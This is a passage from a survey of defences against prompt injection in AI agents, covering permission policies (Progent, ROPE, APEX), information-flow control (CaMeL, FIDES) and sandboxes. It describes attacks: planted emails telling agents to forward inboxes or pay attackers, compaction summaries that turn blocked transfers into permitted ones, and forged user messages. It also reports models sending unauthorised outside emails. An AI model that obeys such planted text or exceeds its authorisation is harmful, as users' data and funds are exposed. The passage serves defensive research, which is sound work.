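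When the agent requests a tool call, ordinary code checks the call against the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid calls. If a forbidding rule matches, the code blocks the call. Otherwise, the code allows the call only if an allowing rule matches, so a tool that nobody has written rules for is unavailable by default.

A language model writes the policy, at first using only the list of tools and the user's request, both of which Progent treats as trusted. In the example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in a particular email, so the first policy allows only a search for that email. The to-do list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs permission to read other emails and post to Slack.

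Updating the policy is risky because the text that justifies the new permissions is outside text, which an attacker may have written. Progent therefore splits the update into steps. The language model first decides whether the latest tool call could require a change, without seeing the result of the call. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then looks for any tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. Writing *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that policy *P* allows, it tests whether

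*A*(*P*new) ⊆ *A*(*P*old).

If this holds, the update narrows permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it expands them and needs approval from a person or through a setting chosen in advance.

Adding the email and Slack tools is an expansion. When the agent then finds that the user's Slack name is alice, limiting messages to that name is a narrowing. The agent then reads an email containing a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If the instruction misleads the policy-writing model, the model proposes to allow send_email, and the solver flags an expansion that the approver can reject. Without approval, no rule allows the email, so if the agent tries to send it, it receives an error and goes on to post the summary.

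Shi and colleagues prove that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals. The proof does not cover whether the first policy was right or whether the approver chooses well.

### How well Progent works

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both benchmarks.

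However, these results don't test the proof, because the researchers imitated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so the solver's warnings had no effect. The low rates mostly show that GPT-4o wrote good policies, even after reading planted text. The first policy, without updates, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so that person would see few requests, though people also approve requests they shouldn't.

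Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. For this reason, the researchers excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules did block these attacks, because the people who wrote them knew which tools to trust.

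Progent also helps models that already resist attacks. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% of the time with it. For a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, the success rate fell from 4.8% to 0.3%.

Narisetty and colleagues reran the AgentDojo test in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both agent and policy writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three workplaces and repeated the study three times. They also wrote an adaptive attack that described the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, to try to get the policy writer to allow it.

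| Workplace | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the ordinary one. The researchers suspect that the gentler wording aimed at the policy writer also made the text less persuasive to the agent. If so, the result partly reflects a weak attack. They tried only one hand-written template and did not test attacks that relied solely on tools the policy already allowed. They also have a commercial interest in defences outside the model, which is another reason for caution. Still, the result agrees with Shi and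 colleagues' own adaptive tests, and with AutoDojo, where Progent kept attack success near zero against revised attacks.

Progent's overhead and loss of utility were much greater than in the original study. It required about 15 times as many model calls per task, and utility roughly halved in Slack and Workspace. A likely reason is that a small model writes worse policies than GPT-4o and blocks tools the task needs. An operator who chose a cheap model to write policies could therefore lose more money from failed tasks than they saved.

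### From a vague request to an exact policy

The developer of a phone app knows roughly what the app will do and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent, because the user sets the task in ordinary language and the details emerge along the way. A permission rule needs exact tools and values, but the request may be as ambiguous as "deal with this bill". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for formal verification of generated policies, to prove that they enforce the intended constraints, but such a proof would need a precise statement of what the user intended.

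Writing the rules by hand is difficult. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people often get wrong. It also warns that planted text could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. Progent's solver can detect this, but detection only helps if the approver rejects the change.

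A policy that never changes is safer but soon blocks legitimate work. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave an agent two tasks in a row, with no attack. When Progent kept the policy it had written for the first request, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions (12%). When Progent wrote a new policy for each request, the agent completed the second task in 41 of 60 (68%). The researchers modified Progent to do this, because its standard integrations write one policy per session.

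### How a summary can grant permissions

Fei and colleagues then found a way for an attacker to influence those new policies. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, the application has a model summarise the earlier conversation and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, inserted the summary as a user message in all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded. Progent uses the latest user message to determine what the user wants, so it can treat the summary as the user's request.

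In the paper's main example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker. The agent tries to obey, but Progent blocks the transfer because answering the question doesn't require any payments. When the agent's context is later compacted into a summary, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent then writes a new policy based on this summary, and the policy allows exactly one transfer, to the attacker.

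Summaries inserted as user messages led to a policy that named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 banking cases. The same summaries never led to such a policy when presented as tool results. When a small model wrote the summaries, planted instructions succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases under Progent and in 33 with no defence.

Better summarising models tend to flag planted instructions as suspicious, but they rarely flag false data. In test sessions, the user had already specified an account for the rent, and a planted notice stated a different one. When the user later asked to pay the rent, policies based on the user's own words never allowed payment to the attacker's account. Policies based on summaries from leading models allowed it in 91% of cases with one policy writer and 59% with another.

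No amount of care in reading the text can fully solve this. Let *p*L be the probability that the policy allows payment to an account when a legitimate source wrote the record containing it, and *p*A the probability when an attacker did. Fei and colleagues prove that, for any system that sees only text and no reliable information about its authors,

*p*L − *p*A ≤ TV.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how well anyone could distinguish the two cases from the text. It ranges from 0, when the cases look statistically identical, to 1, when they can always be distinguished. If an attacker imitates a genuine notice perfectly, a system that accepts 90% of genuine notices will also accept 90% of the forged ones.

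Leaving account numbers out of the summary did not work either. In 41% of the banking cases, the policy still allowed the attacker's transfer, often because it put no restriction on the recipient. The researchers' solution is to keep giving the agent the summary but give the policy writer only the user's messages, complete, unaltered and in order. The application attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives. If any check on the messages fails, the policy allows nothing.

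With this change, no attack succeeded in 40 test sessions, and eight adaptive attacks failed too. An attacker can still make the agent stop by causing a check to fail. The method also treats text that a user pastes into a message as the user's own words, so it would not have helped the employee in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

### When other people's text has to influence an action

Relying on the user's words works less well when the task depends on something another person wrote. Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in Ben's report. The agent has to let Ben's text affect the update. Systems such as CaMeL handle outside text by labelling data and restricting where it can go. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) instead proposes allowing an action only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission to take that action under the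 organisation's existing access rules. If Ben may not edit customer records, the agent can't make the update after reading his report, whatever the report contains.

The agent's authority is thus the intersection of the permissions of everyone who influenced it, and reading another document can reduce that authority but not increase it. The application needs a record of who wrote everything the model reads, but it doesn't have to detect prompt injections. If Ava copies an outsider's text into a new document and the system records only Ava as the author, the outsider's lack of permission no longer limits the agent. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their rule prevents people from gaining permissions through the agent, but they assume that authorship records are accurate and that copied text keeps its original authors. Ordinary copying and pasting breaks the second assumption unless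 the software tracks it.

The rule could also block much useful work. The company that sends a bill normally has no permission to make payments from the customer's account, so applying the rule strictly would stop the banking assistant from paying any bill it had read. Reordering the work sometimes helps, for example by having the agent finish a sensitive action before it opens an outside document, but this doesn't work when the action needs the document's contents.

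Permission to take an action does not make every version of it safe. Someone allowed to edit customer records can still enter a false status. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about how many tasks an agent could complete under their rule. Their AgentDojo runs involved only reading, so they did not test whether the rule stops harmful actions in practice.

### Who sets the limits

The developer of a model can't set most of these limits, because it doesn't know which refunds a shop considers normal or who may see a company's contracts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, divides the work according to what each party controls. Developers should anticipate how people will use their models, improve resistance to prompt injection and help others build safeguards. Deployers, who offer the agent to users, are responsible for least-privilege access, sandboxes, monitoring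 and, where appropriate, audit logs. Users decide how much access to grant, and they should understand the risks and be able to withdraw permissions. This division suits the Forum's members because it leaves much of the work to their customers, but deployers are usually the ones who can change the permissions.

The joint guidance from the cyber agencies divides the work among developers, vendors and operators. Here "developer" includes anyone who builds an agent, even on another company's model. Developers should give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and deny access to agents that are not in a trusted registry. Developers and vendors should prevent agents from changing their own privileges. If one agent passes permissions to another, the grant should expire at a set time and leave a record of who authorised it. Vendors and operators should give agents narrow access at first,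 extend it gradually and reduce it after failures.

One of the guidance's scenarios shows how much depends on the operator. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Because these actions use a trusted identity, the logs look normal and the organisation is slow to notice.

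The Forum sees promise in giving an agent permissions for one task and revoking them immediately afterwards, but regards the approach as unsolved. These permissions suit a single purchase better than a recurring job, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, where the user would have to keep granting the same access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are more cautious, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

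## Keeping untrusted text from steering actions

Permission checks evaluate the action an agent proposes, while other designs limit what can influence that action. The simplest design never gives an agent the full combination of abilities an attacker needs. More complex designs let the agent keep those abilities but prevent outside text from determining which tools it calls or where it sends data.

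### Combinations to avoid

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, because an attacker can plant text that makes such an agent fetch the data and send it to them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. It says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session. These properties are similar to Willison's but worded differently.

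| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text | "Exposure to untrusted content" | "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs" |
| Access | "Access to your private data" | "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data" |
| Effect | "The ability to externally communicate" | "An agent can change state or communicate externally" |

The trifecta concerns data theft, so it includes only communication that could carry stolen data. The Rule of Two also covers access to sensitive systems and changes such as deleting files. Under the Rule of Two, an agent that needs all three properties in one session may still run under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

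An email assistant that reads the whole inbox and sends replies breaks both rules. An attacker could send it a spam message with instructions to collect private emails and forward them. Meta suggests several fixes. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, though a friend might still forward an attacker's text. It could work without private data, which suits a test environment but not a real inbox. It could also send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Restricting what it sends is probably the most practical fix because the assistant can still read everything.

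Suppose the developer removes the sending tool but lets the assistant delete messages. The trifecta is gone, but the assistant still has all three properties in the Rule of Two, because deleting a message changes state. The developer would also have to look for less obvious ways for data to leave. Willison points out that loading an image from a web address, or showing the user a link to click, can send data to an attacker's server.

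In *New prompt injection papers*, a post from November 2025, Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe. An agent with both can do harm even without access to private data. For example, planted text could make an agent that posts on a company's public account publish something damaging. Meta could answer that the account is a sensitive system, but then nearly anything worth changing would count as sensitive, and the rule would permit much less than it seems to.

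An agent can also switch between permitted combinations. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. This works for research followed by private analysis, but not for an assistant that must read and answer a stranger's email.

### One model plans, another reads

For assistants of that kind, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them.

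If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`, then to have `$VAR1` summarized. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user. Because the privileged model plans the whole task using only the variable names, an instruction in the email never reaches the model that could act on it.

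The quarantined model's answer may pass to the privileged model only if the controller can verify that it is harmless, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories. Willison still called the solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through undoes the protection. The summary could also contain a message that persuades the user to do something unwise.

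Researchers at Google DeepMind later also found that planted text can change the data that the planned steps use. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who edits the notes can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model doesn't read them. But the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from them, and planted text can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out the planned steps and sends the document to the attacker.

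### How CaMeL handles Bob's document

The same researchers designed CaMeL to close this gap, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program, written in a restricted form of the Python language. For Bob's document, the program would look roughly like this:

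```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
title = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which is ordinary software, not a language model. As it runs each line, the interpreter records where every value came from. The notes come from a file that other people may have edited, so the address taken from them is also untrusted. The program can require the quarantined model's answer to be formatted as an email address, which blocks a paragraph of instructions but not a false address.

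Before running the last line, the interpreter checks a security policy. The policy might always allow reading the notes but allow emails only to trusted recipients. If Bob's address is among the user's known contacts, the interpreter sends the email. If an attacker has replaced it with an unfamiliar one, the interpreter stops and can prompt the user to approve the message.

An attacker could also leave Bob's address alone and change the document's name, so that Bob receives a list of salaries. The check on the recipient would not catch this. CaMeL's labels, which it calls capabilities, can also record who may read a piece of data, so a policy could block the email if Bob is not allowed to read the salary list. But someone has to write that policy, and the researchers name the work of writing and maintaining policies as one of CaMeL's main limitations.

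According to the published results given by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 model solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. An operator would therefore lose about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended agent can do. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. A cheaper model could do the quarantined reading, and if it ran on the user's own device, the provider of the privileged model would never see the private data.

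CaMeL assumes the usual attacker for such systems, one who can write anything in at least one outside source and knows how the defence works, but cannot change the user's request, the models or the interpreter. It does not try to stop attacks that only produce misleading text, such as a false summary.

The paper also demonstrates two side channels, which reveal information through a program's behaviour. One exploits actions that depend indirectly on a secret. For example, if a program visits a website only when a confidential figure is above a certain level, the website's owner learns something about the figure from the visit, even though the program never sends it. The other exploits errors that an attacker triggers on purpose, since whether the program stops can depend on a secret. The paper discusses a third channel, based on timing, which the implementation mitigates.

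### Labels and how they spread

CaMeL's record of where data came from is a form of information-flow control, which labels data and blocks actions that would move it where its label forbids. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory for agents and describes FIDES, a system the team built at Microsoft.

FIDES gives data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which marks it as public or secret or lists the people who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind, so trusted text combined with untrusted text becomes untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one file and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a text that draws on both.

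Policies then use the labels to restrict actions. One policy in the paper allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. Another, for confidentiality, allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents. The confidentiality policy limits where secret data can go, but it does not stop a prompt injection on its own, because planted text can still trigger a message.

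The difficulty comes when data passes through a language model. Any part of the input may have influenced any part of the answer, so the safe assumption is that all of it did. If the model's context contains messages *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, its response gets the label

*L*(response) = *L*(*m*₁) ⊔ *L*(*m*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ *L*(*m*ₙ),

where ⊔ stands for the combining rule just described. Adding a message can make this label more restrictive but never less. An agent that checks the weather on a public website therefore carries an untrusted label for the rest of the conversation, and under the policy for consequential actions it can no longer pay a bill, even though the weather has nothing to do with the payment. In a long session, nearly everything ends up untrusted.

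*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats separating the sources inside a model as an open research challenge. Costa and colleagues mention a partial solution, in which software estimates which messages influenced a response and regenerates it from those messages alone. FIDES avoids the problem by keeping data with restrictive labels out of the planning model's context. If a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Otherwise the model sees the result. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this approach, which CaMeL also uses, to Willison's dual-model pattern.

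FIDES also accounts for how much information an answer can carry. A planning model can have an isolated model read a stored email and answer only yes or no. That answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits. A policy may let a yes or no from an untrusted email influence an action while blocking free text from the same email. An attacker could still make the answer wrong, but could not use it to supply an account number.

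FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it used suitable policies. Attacks succeeded without the policy checks, so hiding data in variables was not enough by itself. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, its added mechanisms reduced utility by 6.3%. Like CaMeL, FIDES controls only direct flows of data, so someone who can watch the order of its tool calls may still infer a little. Preventing this would mean banning almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

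### When outside text has to decide

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final answer would solve it whatever the data contains. Sending the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the steps are the same for any emails. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data-dependent, because the agent cannot know which tools it needs until it reads the list. Anyone who can add to the list can therefore influence what the agent does.

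Isolation works best on tasks whose steps are known in advance. But in a task such as "if this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar", a stranger's text has to cause an action. A yes-or-no answer can determine whether to create the event, but the date and place still have to come from the email. CaMeL asks the user, who may approve without looking closely. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences, because nobody has a principled account of which ones an agent can do safely. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds on AgentPI, a benchmark of tasks that depend on what the agent finds. None combined strong security, high utility and speed. Some of those that controlled the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

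The initial labels also have to be correct. Like Fei and colleagues' method, FIDES and CaMeL treat pasted text as the user's own words. Narisetty and colleagues also note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted by default. If a developer forgets to label one tool, an attacker's text could get through with full authority, and every later check would treat it as trusted even though the check itself was working correctly.

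AgentDojo misses much of the usefulness that agents lose under isolation, because only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn*, which cover shopping, software development and daily life, require such changes. Each task also contains at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a checkout page telling the customer to log in first, so a defence that ignores every outside instruction will fail. The results below are for agents running GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model and replaces GPT-4o. DRIFT makes a plan and security constraints at the start, then uses a validator to permit some departures from them.

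| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tools chosen in advance | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign (70B) | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL's attack success rate of zero means little here, because the agent completed none of the tasks. *AgentDyn* attributes this to CaMeL's fixed program, which cannot respond to a login page that the planning model did not expect. That is probably only part of the explanation. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out when they ran their AutoDojo attacks on the same benchmark, because it would need extensive policies written for each of the three settings. *AgentDyn* also told agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, although CaMeL relies on the user to approve exceptions. The result shows that unmodified CaMeL does not work on such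 tasks, but not how well it would do with carefully written policies and a user present.

Meta SecAlign looks like the best compromise in the table, but the attacks tested were fixed, and adaptive attacks have beaten it far more often. The benchmark paper says that its attacks are weak against the latest models and that the main goal was to measure lost utility.

### Can an agent always be fooled?

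*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data misses part of the problem. Its example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. Even if the email contains no hidden command, it can mislead the agent if that statement is false. An agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore genuine approvals.

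Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. The theory judges a flow of information by the norms of its context, which cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it may pass. They apply the theory to actions. In their account, an attacker falsifies one of these details, for example by forging the sender or inventing an approval, so that the action would be appropriate if the detail were true.

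The argument's main premises are that an agent has to act on some claims it cannot verify and that an attacker can make a false claim look exactly like a true one. An agent that cannot tell the two apart has to treat them alike, as in Fei and colleagues' proof about summaries, so blocking more of these attacks means refusing more honest requests.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise does not always hold. An application may be able to check a sender's digital signature, look up the approval in a database or ask the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this and say their theorem does not prove that an indistinguishable pair of situations will always exist. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents act with less supervision, because each check covers only some claims and attackers can keep inventing new contexts. This forecast is plausible, but it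 supports the word "may" in their title better than the word "always".

They also attacked an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked only for tasks that involved reading, and the attacker, another language model, tried to make the assistant send an email. The attacker knew the assistant's system prompt and could revise its message up to 15 times in each of three attempts. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimised emails. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user, which the assistant took as real permission. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

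This is strong evidence against letting a model judge whether it has permission, but it doesn't support the impossibility argument, because the two situations could be told apart here. The application had the text the user typed, and a system like Progent could have withheld the sending tool when the request only required reading.

Agents also made mistakes with no attacker involved. In another test, a colleague's email requested both an authorised internal task and an unauthorised message to an outsider. Out of 100 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. However, users often delegate too casually to state such a rule.

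### Letting a model judge a little

In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, published two months before Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paper, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about what a model can safely judge. They agree that fixed plans are too brittle, since even a harmless error, such as a missing software package, can make the planned steps impossible. An agent therefore has to revise its plan and permissions as it works, which gives outside text a chance to influence both. Simple rules can't always distinguish a reasonable revision from a malicious one, so Xiang and colleagues would let a language model decide some cases.

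The surrounding system would strictly limit what that model sees and what it may decide. The model might see only a structured description of a proposed change to the plan and answer whether the change is malicious, rather than read a web page and judge whether it is safe. This gives an attacker much less room to persuade the model, and developers can train it for one narrow task. But the attacker may still control part of the description. If a web page recommends a malicious package with a plausible name, the proposed change would be to install a package that appears relevant. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this case, and say that even a perfect model could not resolve some ambiguities without a person or an organisation's policy. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian largely agree with them on that point.

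The newer system *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model an even smaller role. Before the task begins, the model reads the user's request and sets a rule for each sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment. Depending on the rule, the value must appear in the user's request, in a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, or in protected records such as the log of the user's past orders. The agent can then call tools in any order, but whenever it tries to change something or send data out, ordinary code checks that each guarded value appears in an accepted source.

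If a user asks the agent to follow Alice's email, ROPE can accept an address from a message that the mail system has authenticated as hers, but not from one that merely names her as the sender. If an email contains an invented quotation from the user, that should fail too, because ROPE labels the quotation as part of the email. ROPE would help less with Bob's document. Outsiders may be able to edit the notes file, so ROPE would block the email unless Bob's address also appeared in an accepted source.

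On AgentDyn, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 22 of 60 tasks with ROPE, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. Without a defense, it completed 28 tasks, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. It completed 11 tasks with DRIFT and 4 with Progent. The exact figures are uncertain with so few tasks, but the gap is large, and across four models, attack success with ROPE was between 0.2% and 0.3%. ROPE's researchers prove that a value found only in text an attacker can write never reaches a guarded argument, however the attacker words it. The proof assumes that authentication works and that the tools are trustworthy. It does not cover side channels or misleading replies to the user.

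*APEX* (2026) describes a system that likewise fixes the rules before the agent reads anything untrusted. It compiles the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and how the agent may obtain each argument. For example, a contract might require the account number to come from the table row with the largest amount. The number isn't set until the agent reads the table. When the agent proposes a payment, APEX works out the account number again from its records and rejects the payment if the two numbers differ.

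APEX also places unpredictable markers in outside content, at points from which no permitted route leads to an action. If a marker appears in a proposed action, the agent must have used information that the task did not call for. APEX can then hand the remaining work to a new agent that has not seen the suspect text. In tests, the attack success rate was zero on five of six benchmarks and 0.56% on the sixth. It was also zero under adaptive attacks that arrived through ordinary tools, MCP servers and skills (packages of instructions and code that an agent can load).

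These guarantees depend on the contract matching what the user wanted. When several values satisfy the contract, a model still chooses among them, and the proof assumes it chooses correctly. *APEX* also excludes attacks in which the user has authorised both the action and the use of the attacker's text. For example, a user may ask an agent to answer an email based on the earlier messages. If one of those messages falsely says that the two sides agreed a price, the agent may confirm that price without breaking the contract. *APEX* leaves such cases to a separate safety policy written for the task.

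## Sandboxes and network limits

Systems such as ROPE and APEX check an agent's tool calls, but most coding agents have a tool that can do almost anything because it runs commands on a computer. A tool call may show that the agent is trying to run a project's tests, but not what those tests will do. Tests are programs, so they can open files and connect to the internet. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses), argues that checks in the application are insufficient for this reason.

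A sandbox sets its limits at a lower level, where they apply to the command and every program it starts. An attacker therefore gains nothing by having an approved program call a forbidden one.

### Processes, containers and virtual machines

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls files, memory and network connections, so a program must go through it to open a file or send data. Sandboxes differ mainly in whether the enclosed program shares a kernel with the rest of the machine.

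A process sandbox attaches rules to a running program, such as "write only in this folder", and the kernel blocks requests that break them. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux are examples. A container gives a program its own view of the machine, with separate files and list of running programs, but normally still relies on the host's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs a second operating system with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor keeps this guest system separate from the host.

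| Type | What it separates | What it shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Access to files and networks, by rule | The kernel and most of the system | Very little delay |
| Container | Files, running programs and network settings | The kernel | Time to start the container |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system | The hardware, through the hypervisor | Time to start a full system, and more memory |

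Code in a process sandbox or an ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so it may be able to use a flaw in that kernel to take over the computer. In a virtual machine, the code would have to get past the guest's kernel and then the hypervisor. NVIDIA recommends virtual machines for coding agents because these agents run arbitrary code by design, and says the added delay is often modest compared with the wait for the language model. gVisor is a compromise, a container system that handles the program's requests in a separate kernel. NVIDIA prefers it to sharing the host's kernel but thinks it may be weaker than a virtual machine.

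### Files, credentials and connections

Any of these enclosures needs rules about what may pass in and out. One of NVIDIA's mandatory rules bans writing outside the workspace, the folder where the agent works. Some files elsewhere on a computer run automatically, for example when the user opens a terminal. An agent that could change one of these files could have its code run later outside the sandbox.

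NVIDIA also recommends limits on reading, but does not require them. These limits would let the sandbox read the few outside files it needs to start up and then block the rest. Leaving them optional makes sense only if the network limits hold, since a stolen key does little harm while it stays on the machine.

Agents often need to use passwords and keys that should stay outside the sandbox. Deno Sandbox, a commercial service for running code, gives the code a placeholder instead of the real key (Willison, 2026). When the code sends a request to the service that the key is for, a proxy (a program that relays traffic) replaces the placeholder with the real key, so a stolen placeholder is useless elsewhere. In November 2026, Willison released three sandbox servers with a similar mechanism. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can run outside these servers and send in only the code to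 be executed.

A manipulated agent can still use a key it can't see. If the key opens a customer database, the proxy will attach it to harmful requests as well as useful ones. NVIDIA therefore advises applying least privilege to credentials too. It also advises discarding sandboxes regularly, because old ones accumulate credentials and private code from earlier projects.

A sandbox that denies network access by default refuses every connection except those on an allowlist or those the user approves. The rule also has to cover DNS lookups, which can leak data, as in Claude Code's ping leak. NVIDIA recommends that sandboxes use only designated, trusted DNS servers.

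### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic uses a different enclosure for each of three products, based partly on how well the user can supervise the agent. Most Claude Code users are developers who can read a command and judge whether it is safe. Many users of Cowork, an agent for general office work, can't do that.

| Product | Enclosure | What a manipulated agent could still reach |
|---|---|---|
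| claude.ai | Short-lived gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Files in the session, and services the user has connected |
| Claude Code | Process sandbox on the user's computer | The project folder, other files it can read, and approved network destinations |
| Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The shared folder, connected services, approved network destinations and local MCP servers |

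Code that Claude runs in claude.ai executes in a container rather than on the user's machine, and the container's files last only for the session. A breakout would therefore mainly endanger Anthropic and its other customers. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot access the files on the user's computer. The container restricts only the code. If the user has connected a mailbox, the connector's permissions determine what a manipulated model could do there.

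Claude Code would be of limited use without access to the developer's files and command line. Its sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network connections by default. Within those limits, the agent can work with far fewer approval prompts. A manipulated agent could still ruin the project or read private files elsewhere on the computer. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a sandbox with these settings would have let the agent read the employee's cloud credentials but not send them out.

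A process outside Claude Code's sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it. A persuasive planted instruction or a careless approval can therefore cause a command to run outside the sandbox. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also describes this sandbox as optional, so some users may not have turned it on.

Cowork's virtual machine contains only the folder the user has chosen and a folder of Claude's settings. The user's credentials stay on the host, and the virtual machine receives a limited session token that can expire or be invalidated without affecting the user's login. Users can share a folder as read-only, or let Claude edit files but not delete them. The software must find where a shortcut leads before checking the path, because a shortcut inside an approved folder can point to a file outside it.

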